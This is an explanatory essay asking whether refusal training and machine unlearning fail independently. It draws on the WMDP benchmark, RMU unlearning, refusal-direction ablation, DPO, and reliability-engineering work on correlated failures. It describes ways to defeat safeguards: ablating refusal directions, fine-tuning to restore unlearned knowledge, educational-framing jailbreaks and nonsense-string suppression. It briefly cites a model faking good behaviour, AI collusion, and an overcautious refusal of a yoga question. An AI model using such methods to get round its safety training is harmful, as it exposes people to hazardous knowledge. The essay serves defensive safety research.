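# Are refusal training and machine unlearning independent defences against the recovery of hazardous knowledge?

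## The two defences and the question about them

Developers train large language models on text from across the internet, including technical material that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Nobody can reliably filter all of it out beforehand, so a finished model may be able to explain it. Developers have two main ways to address this with further training. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Machine unlearning changes the model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the hazardous knowledge. A developer can apply both to the same model, hoping that one will stop harmful answers that the other lets through. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what each method changes inside the model.

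### How a model holds what it knows

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every question. When somebody types a question, the model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the list using its own weights and adds the result back in. The list at a given layer and word position is called an activation, and the model computes new activations for each question. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next word.

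A model stores knowledge in its weights, though not in a form that anyone could look up. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example. Suppose one number inside a layer goes up whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, however the text describes it, and one number in the layer's output stands for "in San Francisco". A single large weight joining the two then stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. In real models, neither idea has its own number, and the weights that store one fact also help store many others. Most of this knowledge seems to be stored in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which hold more than two thirds of a model's weights. The evidence comes from studies that probed and edited facts in trained models, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes it as strong. Attention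 heads, which carry information from one word position to another, also recall some facts.

There are two ways to make such a model stop telling people where the bridge is. An engineer could set the joining weight to zero, which removes the fact, or leave the weight alone and train a later layer to cancel the "San Francisco" signal before it reaches the output, which suppresses the fact. Someone who reads only the output can't tell which method was used. With suppression, though, anything that disturbs the later layer may bring the fact back.

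### Directions and ablation

Researchers often treat an activation, which is a list of numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The space typically has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea. The activation at some word might be (10, 5), which is ten steps east and five steps north. A direction is a line in this space along which some property varies. For example, the property could be how close the model is to refusing, and its line could run roughly north-east, along the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The amount of "about to refuse" in the activation is how far the point lies along that line, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.

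Ablating the direction means subtracting that part. Ten steps along (0.6, 0.8) is (6, 8), and subtracting this moves the point to (4, −3), which has no "about to refuse" component. In general, an activation x becomes x − (x · r)r, where r is the arrow. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula, and also adds a multiple of r to push a model towards refusing. If a model stops refusing after the direction is ablated, its refusals depended on something along that direction.

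Ablation can also have side effects. Suppose the same model represents whether the text is in French along a direction at right angles to refusal, (0.8, −0.6). The reading along that direction is 5 both before and after the ablation. Now suppose the model represents whether the subject is chemistry along the direction due east. That reading drops from 10 to 4, even though the ablation targeted only refusal, because the chemistry and refusal directions partly overlap. If refusal and unlearning work through overlapping directions in a real model, an attacker who erases one may also damage the other.

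Researchers usually find a direction by averaging a model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found its refusal direction this way, using harmful and harmless inputs. But in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect cases that a single direction does not describe. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, and one study found no linear representation for relations that rarely appear in the training text, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. They argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a particular model, a particular place in it, a definition of the property and a dataset. Hazardous knowledge consists of many facts, so there is no strong reason to expect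 a single direction to represent it.

### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP test

"Hazardous knowledge" here means technical knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that would bring a person closer to causing serious harm. It is hard to measure directly because a public test of how to make weapons would itself be a hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about precursors, close neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%.

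At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed those that seemed too sensitive to publish. The 122 biology questions withheld this way provide a useful check on the proxy. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for using the test in biology, but it is not evidence about the other two subjects. The biology part is also the most informative because Zephyr-7B started at 65.5% there but at only 42.9% in cybersecurity, which leaves a defence much more room to lower the biology score before it reaches chance. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

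Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The second claim seems right. The first assumes that a model that cannot pick the right answer does not know it, which is false when the knowledge has been suppressed.

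The score also doesn't show whether a model would refuse. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two ordinary chat models the WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Llama-3.1-8B almost always answered the multiple-choice versions of questions that it had declined in most of its open-ended runs, and it was right about as often as on questions that it never declined. An ordinary model with general refusal training can therefore have a high WMDP score and still refuse open-ended questions. Refusal training aimed at one subject, however, can lower the score. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained Zephyr-7B to prefer a refusal over the correct answer on hazardous biology, and its score fell below 30%, close to its score after unlearning. Since either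 defence can produce a low WMDP score, other evidence is needed to tell which one did.

### What each defence is for

Refusal training governs whether the model answers. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model on many harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal. In other versions, people or another model judge pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely. Either way, the developer relies on the model to generalise from the examples to requests it has never met. A model that generalises too far refuses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, while one that generalises too little is open to jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to produce what its safeguards should block. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on restricting what models can do, note that attackers have long got past refusals by presenting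 a harmful request as an educational one. They class this kind of training as mainly suppression; its aim does not require removing the knowledge.

Unlearning is supposed to limit what the model is able to answer. The developer needs a forget set of text the model should lose, such as papers on a dangerous branch of virology, and a retain set covering what it should keep, such as general biology. Training then changes the model's behaviour or its activations on the forget set while holding them steady on the retain set. The idea comes from privacy law, where a person may ask a company to delete data that a model has already learned from. The strictest standard for success, as Łucki and colleagues describe it, is that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the deleted data.

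Unlearning has to do more for safety than for privacy. A deletion request concerns particular records, which the company can list. Hazardous knowledge is a whole area of competence, and the forget set is only a sample of it, so unlearning has to generalise, as refusal training does. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points to two further difficulties. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and a model may be able to rebuild what it has lost from harmless pieces that it kept. The paper says that the model should neither exhibit nor retain what is in the forget set, but it describes the means as "suppression or removal". Suppression and removal differ, because a method can stop a model from exhibiting a fact that it still retains.

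### Why unlearning looked like a second line of defence

By early 2024 the main safeguard against misuse was refusal training, but researchers had shown repeatedly that jailbreaks could stop a model from refusing. Another proposal was to filter hazardous text out of the training data, but an attacker could put the information back by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as an answer to jailbreaks, arguing that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user wants.

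The unlearning method RMU disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. An early form of it lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model might have kept the knowledge and merely declined to use it, but simple classifiers trained to read the right answers off its activations did only slightly better than chance. In a test on a larger model, Yi-34B, an automated jailbreak search succeeded against the ordinary version in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

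The striking jailbreak result rests on only two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. The classifiers' failure to recover answers from the model's activations is better evidence, but a classifier is one simple tool, and another might succeed. Unlearning also removed more harmless knowledge than the small overall loss on MMLU suggests. Zephyr-7B's score on the test's virology section fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which means that the model lost ordinary virology along with the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues presented unlearning as one measure among several, and suggested that a developer could keep the original model for vetted researchers who need the knowledge removed from the public version.

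### What an attacker can reach

How much any of this protects depends on what the attacker can get at, and three levels of access matter.

An attacker with only prompt access can send text to the model and read its output, perhaps along with the probabilities of the next words. The weights and activations stay on the provider's machines. Jailbreaks are the typical attack here, and a model that lacked the hazardous knowledge even when jailbroken would be most valuable in this setting.

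Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model. The customer sends in training examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer then uses the altered model without holding its weights. A fine-tuning attack uses this service to weaken or undo a protection. Li and colleagues proposed that the provider can counter this by applying unlearning after the customer's training, just before serving the model. If the provider unlearns first and fine-tunes afterwards, the attack can still undo the unlearning.

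Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer respond to attacks on the model. Anyone can download the model and, without being monitored, train it further, read its activations or ablate directions in it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had been through unlearning, its cybersecurity score was restored, and they concluded that their method does not protect openly released models against relearning.

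Access to the weights also helps researchers because it can show whether the model still has the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues assumed this access in their tests for that reason, even though RMU was offered as protection only against people outside the provider. Recovering the knowledge through the weights is good evidence that it was only suppressed, but much weaker evidence that someone with only a chat window could recover it.

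The case for using both defences applies a general argument for layers. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that each kind of restriction on a model has its own characteristic ways of failing, so a developer should combine several. But their layers are the training data, the training of the model and the filters around the finished system, and refusal training and unlearning both belong to the second. Both further train the same weights on a limited set of examples, and if unlearning turns out to be suppression, both leave the knowledge in the model. They could still fail in different ways, and the difference in their aims is some reason to think so. A developer who uses both needs to know how likely one is to hold when the other fails against the same attempt.

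## What it means for two defences to be independent

Engineers have long used the word "independent" loosely. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) recount in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that early researchers on fault-tolerant software wrote of "independent" teams building "independent" programs, in the hope that these would fail "independently". Of these three uses, only independent failure has a formal definition, and separate teams don't guarantee it. Similarly, the different aims of refusal training and unlearning don't prove that they fail independently.

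### Three senses of independence

Two defences are mechanistically independent if they work through different parts of the model, such as different weights or directions, so that someone could disable one without affecting the other. They are statistically independent if knowing that one failed against a given attempt to recover knowledge does not help predict whether the other failed too. They are adversarially independent if an attacker who defeats one must still do all the work of defeating the other.

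Defences with different mechanisms can still fail together. The classic evidence comes from programming, where engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of them, but if failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases. For example, three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, and two programmers overlooked the same one. Because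 their programs used different algorithms, the mistake caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

Different mechanisms don't guarantee adversarial independence either. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) describes a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. An intruder who cuts the power defeats both the alarms and the locks, even though they work quite differently.

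The implications also fail in the other direction, as encryption shows. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels. Suppose all three use the same encryption method, each with its own random key. If attackers can only guess at keys, and all make the same number of guesses, then a lucky guess on one channel gives no information about the others, so the failures are statistically independent even though the mechanism is identical. But if the encryption method has a serious flaw, anyone who learns of it can read all three channels, so the channels are not adversarially independent, however well the designers chose the keys. Gashi and colleagues concluded that separate keys can add substantially to an attacker's effort but do not make up for a serious weakness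 in the encryption.

If the method is sound, the attacker has to search for each key separately, so the channels are adversarially independent even though they share a mechanism. Their failures may still be correlated, because attackers differ in resources. If 10 attackers out of 100 have the resources to search for as many keys as they like, and the other 90 can't find even one, the same 10 will break every channel. A defender who learns that an attacker has broken the first channel should then expect the second to fall as well.

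None of the three kinds of independence implies another, though each may be some evidence for the others. For example, if researchers found that refusal and unlearning use different directions inside a model, that would support mechanistic independence but would not establish the other two kinds.

### How often both defences fail

A model with both defences gives a harmful answer only if both fail against the same attempt. The model has to try to answer instead of refusing, and its answer has to contain the knowledge that unlearning targeted. Let p1 be the probability that refusal fails and p2 the probability that unlearning fails. The probability of joint failure is then

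p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is zero if the defences are statistically independent, positive if they tend to fail against the same attempts, and negative if they tend to fail against different ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula for combinations of jailbreak defences. It holds for any two yes-or-no events, because it is just the definition of correlation rearranged. The covariance of two such events is the probability that both happen minus p1·p2, the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1−p)).

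Suppose that refusal fails against 20% of attempts and unlearning against 30% (these numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, both defences fail against 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, of attempts. If the failures are correlated, the joint failure rate changes by the correlation times √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is about 0.18, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the rate to about 15%. The rate can't exceed 20%, because both defences can't fail more often than refusal fails alone, and it reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.76. A correlation of 1 is impossible here, since two events can be perfectly correlated only if they are equally likely. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the two failure rates. In this example, 0.76 means that every attempt that gets past refusal also gets past unlearning.

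Correlated defences can still be worth combining. At a correlation of 0.5, adding unlearning to a model with refusal training lowers the rate of harmful answers from 20% to about 15%. If the defences were independent, the rate would fall to 6%, so the developer gets about a third of that reduction. The second defence is useless only if it stops nothing that the first lets through. The benefit also depends on which defence the developer starts with. At the highest possible correlation, adding unlearning to refusal training does nothing, but adding refusal training to unlearning still lowers the rate from 30% to 20%.

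Recent experiments in programming found partial benefits of this sort. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Among the 48 programs that passed an initial test, simultaneous failures occurred on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote still failed less often than a single program, 131 times on average compared with 387. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting groups of three got 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three programs. The comparison with refusal and unlearning is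 loose, because a vote needs a majority whereas either defence can stop a harmful answer alone. But the results suggest that independence is a poor default assumption, especially for things with a common origin.

Failures can be correlated even when the defences share no parts, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Littlewood and Strigini show this for two systems that detect intruders on a network. They assume that the systems fail independently against any specific attack. Even so, the probability that both miss the next attack is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the two systems tend to miss the same attacks.

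The same reasoning applies to refusal and unlearning. Suppose half of all attempts are type A and half are type B, and the two defences fail independently within each type. In both rows of the table below, refusal fails 20% of the time on average and unlearning 30%, as before.

| | Refusal fails (A, B) | Unlearning fails (A, B) | Both fail, over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weaker against type B | 5%, 35% | 10%, 50% | 9% |
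| Each weaker against a different type | 5%, 35% | 50%, 10% | 3% |

Independence over all attempts would give 6%, which is not the best possible result. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. The proposal to use unlearning against jailbreaks fits this description, since refusal training handles jailbreaks worst. Whether it works depends on how well unlearning holds against the attempts that get past refusal, which an average failure rate over all attempts does not measure.

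### What an experiment would have to measure

A researcher could try to measure the correlation by attacking each defence in turn and checking whether the same harmful requests eventually succeed against both. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a developer has a different question. They distinguish three quantities.

Joint failure of two defences can be measured in three ways. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each defence separately, when they may write a new prompt for each. Prompt-level co-failure is whether both defences fail on the same input. The joint-failure formula is about prompt-level co-failure, because p1 and p2 have to refer to the same attempts. The assembled-stack residual is the success rate of an attacker who works directly against the finished system with all its defences in place, which is the rate a developer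 actually faces.

Co-vulnerability can be complete even when co-failure is zero. Suppose one defence blocks strange-looking text and another blocks text with a harmful meaning. For each of ten harmful requests, an attacker finds a fluent prompt that gets past the first defence and a garbled prompt that gets past the second. Each defence can therefore be bypassed on all ten requests. But the second defence catches all the fluent prompts and the first catches all the garbled ones, so no prompt in the collection gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that co-vulnerability can also be low while co-failure is high.

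This zero would not mean that the assembled system is safe, either. The attacker wrote each prompt to beat one defence, and might find prompts that beat both by trying to. The layers can also interact, for instance if one rewrites the prompt before the next receives it. Joint success may therefore be rarer or more common than one would expect from the separate results. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's own tests, which did not include unlearning, it was usually more common.

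Refusal and unlearning are also difficult to assess because they are not separate components. When a model with both defences refuses, nobody can tell from the refusal whether it would otherwise have produced the knowledge. To estimate p1, p2 and their correlation, a researcher would need to send the same prompts to two versions of the model, one with only refusal training and one with only unlearning. The researcher would also need to attack a third version with both, because training for one defence may strengthen or weaken the other. A high success rate against each single-defence model would not show that the combination fails.

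### Common causes of failure

Reliability engineers pay particular attention to correlations that come from a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common-cause failure as an event in which several things fail because of one cause. Such an event can cancel the benefit of having spares. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, reports that such events have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy, although engineers have no standard definition of them.

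Identifying a common cause of failure is more useful than measuring a correlation, because a designer may be able to remove the cause. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to eliminate them or make them less likely, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. Refusal training and unlearning both depend on the model's weights, which are the most obvious candidate for a common cause because further training can change all of them at once. Another candidate is how the model recognises a hazardous subject. If both defences depend on the same internal signal for dangerous biology, a request that fails to trigger it may get past both.

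Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for shared causes of failure across AI safety more broadly. They give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

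Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques by seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The techniques are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, using a weaker system to train a stronger one, debate between AI systems, representation engineering (which reads and alters a model's activations), an AI designed to explain the world without acting in it, and breaking hard tasks into parts that people can supervise. The conditions are:

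- developers' unwillingness to pay for safety
- very large or sudden gains in capability
- a model that learns early on to fake good behaviour
- collusion between AI systems
- broad misbehaviour that emerges after narrow training
- tasks that are as hard to check as to do
- dangerous generalisation from the safety training itself

Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training by a weaker system are the three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods, and they share almost all of their weaknesses.

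Dung and Mai's seven techniques do not include unlearning. The closest match to refusal training is training on human or AI ratings, which developers often use to teach refusals. The closest match to unlearning is probably representation engineering, in which Dung and Mai include circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a model to divert its activations once harmful content begins to form, and RMU also works by disrupting activations. On their analysis, both techniques are vulnerable to early deception and dangerous generalisation, but representation engineering avoids three other weaknesses of training on ratings. This is weak support for expecting refusal training and unlearning to differ in some of their weaknesses. But the comparison rests on Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory, and it concerns catastrophes from highly capable systems more than people trying to extract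 facts from a chatbot. Counting shared weaknesses is also a poor guide to the probability of joint failure, since one shared weakness is enough to defeat both defences if attackers can exploit it reliably.

Refusal training and unlearning both depend on generalisation, the condition that carries over best. If the training examples for both leave out the same kind of request, both defences may fail on it for the same reason.

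### Attackers who look for joint failures

All of this borrows from fields where failures are mostly accidents. When the magazine Foom covered Dung and Mai's paper, a commenter objected that correlations don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make failures coincide when they normally wouldn't. The article's author accepted this as a valid criticism. OscarD similarly argues that an intelligent attacker can probe every layer for its weakest spot and look for a route through all of them. A sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case the defender would do better to build one strong layer. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a government that knows of flaws the software makers haven't found yet.

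Littlewood and Strigini had already replied to a version of this objection, which held that probability does not apply to deliberate attacks. They argued that although attackers may know exactly what they are doing, the defender does not know who will attack, when, or what they will discover, and has to reason about that uncertainty. This seems right, but it only justifies using probabilities and doesn't show that a correlation measured today will still hold later. Alotaibi and Ahmed are more cautious, because the reliability models they draw on assume that the demands on a system come from a fixed distribution, even if it is unknown. An attacker chooses the demands and can change them after finding out what the defences have in common. They conclude that a measured correlation is specific to a combination of defences, attacker and model, and that tests with a weak attacker probably make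 the defences look more diverse than they are.

Layers can make an attack harder even for someone who adapts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models this for computer security. Suppose an attacker makes N independent attempts against n layers, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one attempt gets through every layer is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Since pⁿ shrinks exponentially as n grows, a few more layers can offset a very large increase in the number of attempts.

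The benefit is much smaller against attackers who learn. In Lohn's model, such an attacker keeps trying until they get past a layer, and can then get past it on every later attempt. The number of attempts needed therefore adds across layers instead of multiplying. If two layers each fail 2% of the time, an attacker who never learns needs about 2,500 attempts on average to get past both, while one who learns needs about 98, twice the 49 needed for a single layer.

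Doubling the attacker's work still helps if the defender might notice the attempts. If each layer takes about 20 attempts to break and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, Lohn's formula implies that a learning attacker gets through one layer unnoticed about 38% of the time and through two layers about 14%. A provider that monitors its chat service could benefit from this, but there is no such benefit once the weights are public.

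Lohn's calculation also assumes adversarial independence, meaning that beating one layer does not help an attacker beat the next. The objection calls this assumption into question. It doesn't show that layering is useless, but it changes what a developer should want to know. A low correlation on a fixed set of prompts is reassuring about people who reuse known jailbreaks. Against a capable attacker who studies the model, it matters more whether a single change or discovery would defeat both defences.

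### The case for using both

The argument that refusal training and unlearning protect against each other's failures has four premises:

1. Unlearning removes the hazardous knowledge from the model.
2. Refusal training only blocks the model from expressing the knowledge.
3. So an attacker who defeats refusal gets nothing, because the knowledge is no longer there.
4. An attacker who defeats unlearning, and brings the knowledge back, still faces a model that refuses.

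Premise 3 follows from premise 1, and if premise 1 is strictly true, it doesn't matter whether the failures are correlated. The probability of joint failure can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, and for an attacker who can only send prompts, p2 would be close to zero. Some risk would remain from knowledge that the model could rebuild from harmless facts or that the attacker supplied in the prompt.

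If unlearning instead suppresses the knowledge, premise 3 no longer follows, and an attempt that gets past refusal might also get past unlearning. How often that happens would depend on the correlation. A developer would have to measure it on shared prompts and then test it again by attacking the combined model.

Even if unlearning does remove the knowledge, premise 4 needs separate support, because it assumes that restoring the knowledge does not affect refusal. That is plausible if the attacker's method barely affects the rest of the model. It is less plausible if the attacker fine-tunes the model, because retraining it on the hazardous material also changes the weights that produce its refusals.

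## How refusal works inside a model

Premise 2 of the case for using both defences is that refusal training only blocks the model from expressing hazardous knowledge. But training meant to change what a model says could also damage what it knows, so checking the premise means looking at what refusal training rewards and then at what it changes inside the model.

### What the training rewards

One popular way to train refusals is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same request and marks one of each pair as preferred. To teach refusal, the preferred reply is one that declines. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

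loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the request, y_w is the preferred reply (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply y to request x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

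Suppose a homework helper should not give pupils the answers, and a pupil asks what 12 × 12 is. The preferred reply is "I can't give you the answer, but try 12 × 10 first", and the rejected reply is "144". In this invented example, the original model gives the preferred reply 2% of the time and the rejected one 60% of the time, and β is 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred reply to 8% and lowers the rejected one to 15%, the ratios become 4 and 1/4. The expression inside σ is then 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.39, σ of that is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The weight on this pair also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the pair has less effect on training as the model learns it.

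The formula is a shortcut for an older, two-stage method. Developers used to train a separate model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model using those predictions as a reward r, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known result of this training, in which π(y | x) equals π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. In the model of human choice they used, the probability that someone prefers y_w is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The term that depends only on the request cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the expression in the loss.

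The loss measures only the probabilities of replies, not whether the model can still multiply. It would fall just as far if the model forgot that 12 × 12 is 144 as if it learned to withhold the answer. Training also keeps the model close to the original, which favours small changes. Withholding the answer is probably a smaller change than forgetting it, but the formula alone doesn't determine which one happens.

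### How far the weights move

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the weights of GPT-2, a small, old model, before and after DPO training against toxic language. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 for every set of weights, and the weights that promote toxic words were still there after training.

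In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that DPO made four models less toxic mainly through small shifts across all the neurons in their MLP layers. Roughly half of the neurons ended up pushing the output less towards toxicity and the other half pushed it more, but the net effect was a reduction. An earlier explanation was that DPO turns down a few "toxic neurons", the MLP units that push the output towards toxic words. Giving only those neurons their post-training values produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

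These findings fit premise 2, but toxic language is a way of speaking, and losing it is different from losing knowledge of virology. Small changes in the weights also don't prove that the knowledge is intact, since changes this small were enough to alter the model's behaviour. A better test is to stop a model from refusing and see what it can then say.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identifies a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, taken just before the reply begins.

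Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers ablated the direction, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced harmful replies. Adding the direction increased refusals of harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model refused, saying yoga could be dangerous.

This is the best evidence for premise 2. Ablation deletes a signal and adds no information about the subject, so any real knowledge in the new replies must already have been in the weights. General knowledge also survived. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before ablation and 79.8% after. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models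 learn to refuse.

However, a harmful reply doesn't always require expertise. One of the test requests, for example, was for a defamatory article about a president. On hazardous subjects, the chat models Epifantsev and colleagues studied could pick the right WMDP answers to questions they usually declined in open-ended form, which suggests they had some of the relevant knowledge.

People who can only send prompts may be able to suppress the same direction. In one small model, a string of nonsense text stopped refusals and greatly weakened the signal along this direction. The attention heads that contribute most to the signal normally draw on the harmful request, but they drew on the nonsense instead. Only one string in one model was tested, so this shows only that prompts can have this effect.

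### More than one direction

The ablation did not remove every refusal. In a second set of tests, the ablated Qwen models gave harmful replies to 78% to 84% of requests, but the ablated Llama-2 models, running with their standard safety instructions, did so for only 4% to 23%. Later work found that refusal has more structure than a single direction can describe.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that cause refusals when added and stop them when ablated, instead of relying on averages. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. For example, two basic directions at right angles form a quarter of a plane. Any direction in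 the cone can be used to cause or stop refusals, although more of them work poorly as the number of dimensions grows.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles can still affect each other. They identified a second refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one, and ablating either weakened the other in later layers. In the earlier example, erasing "about to refuse" left the reading for French unchanged because the two directions were at right angles. That is guaranteed only at the layer where the ablation happens, because later layers compute new activations from the altered ones.

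They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They trained several directions to meet this standard. Each could stop some refusals, and in one model ablating several stopped more than ablating one. This is reasonable evidence that refusal has several mechanisms, although the search may have missed some because it used the same target replies for every direction. Comparisons of refusal with unlearning should use a similar standard, because a right angle between their directions would not show that the mechanisms are independent.

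In recent results, one direction still plays the largest role in refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that in Qwen3-8B, ablating the other directions without the main one had much less effect. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) attributes this geometry to the training itself, and reports that training on varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken ablation attacks. If this is right, the single direction arises partly because models are taught a few stock phrases, and developers may be able to change it.

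### Recognising harm without refusing

The 2024 work left open whether the refusal direction represents the decision to refuse or the judgement that a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that models represent the two separately. At the last word of the user's request, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting text that follows the request, they group by whether the model will refuse. The activations for a harmful request that the model wrongly accepts therefore group with those for harmful requests at the first position and with those for accepted requests a few positions later. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1.

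Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what we would expect if that direction represented harm.

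On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, which casts doubt on whether the direction controls refusal. The reply conceded that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making words that express refusal more likely. This makes the name "refusal direction" less apt but strengthens the case that the direction has little to do with what the model knows or judges.

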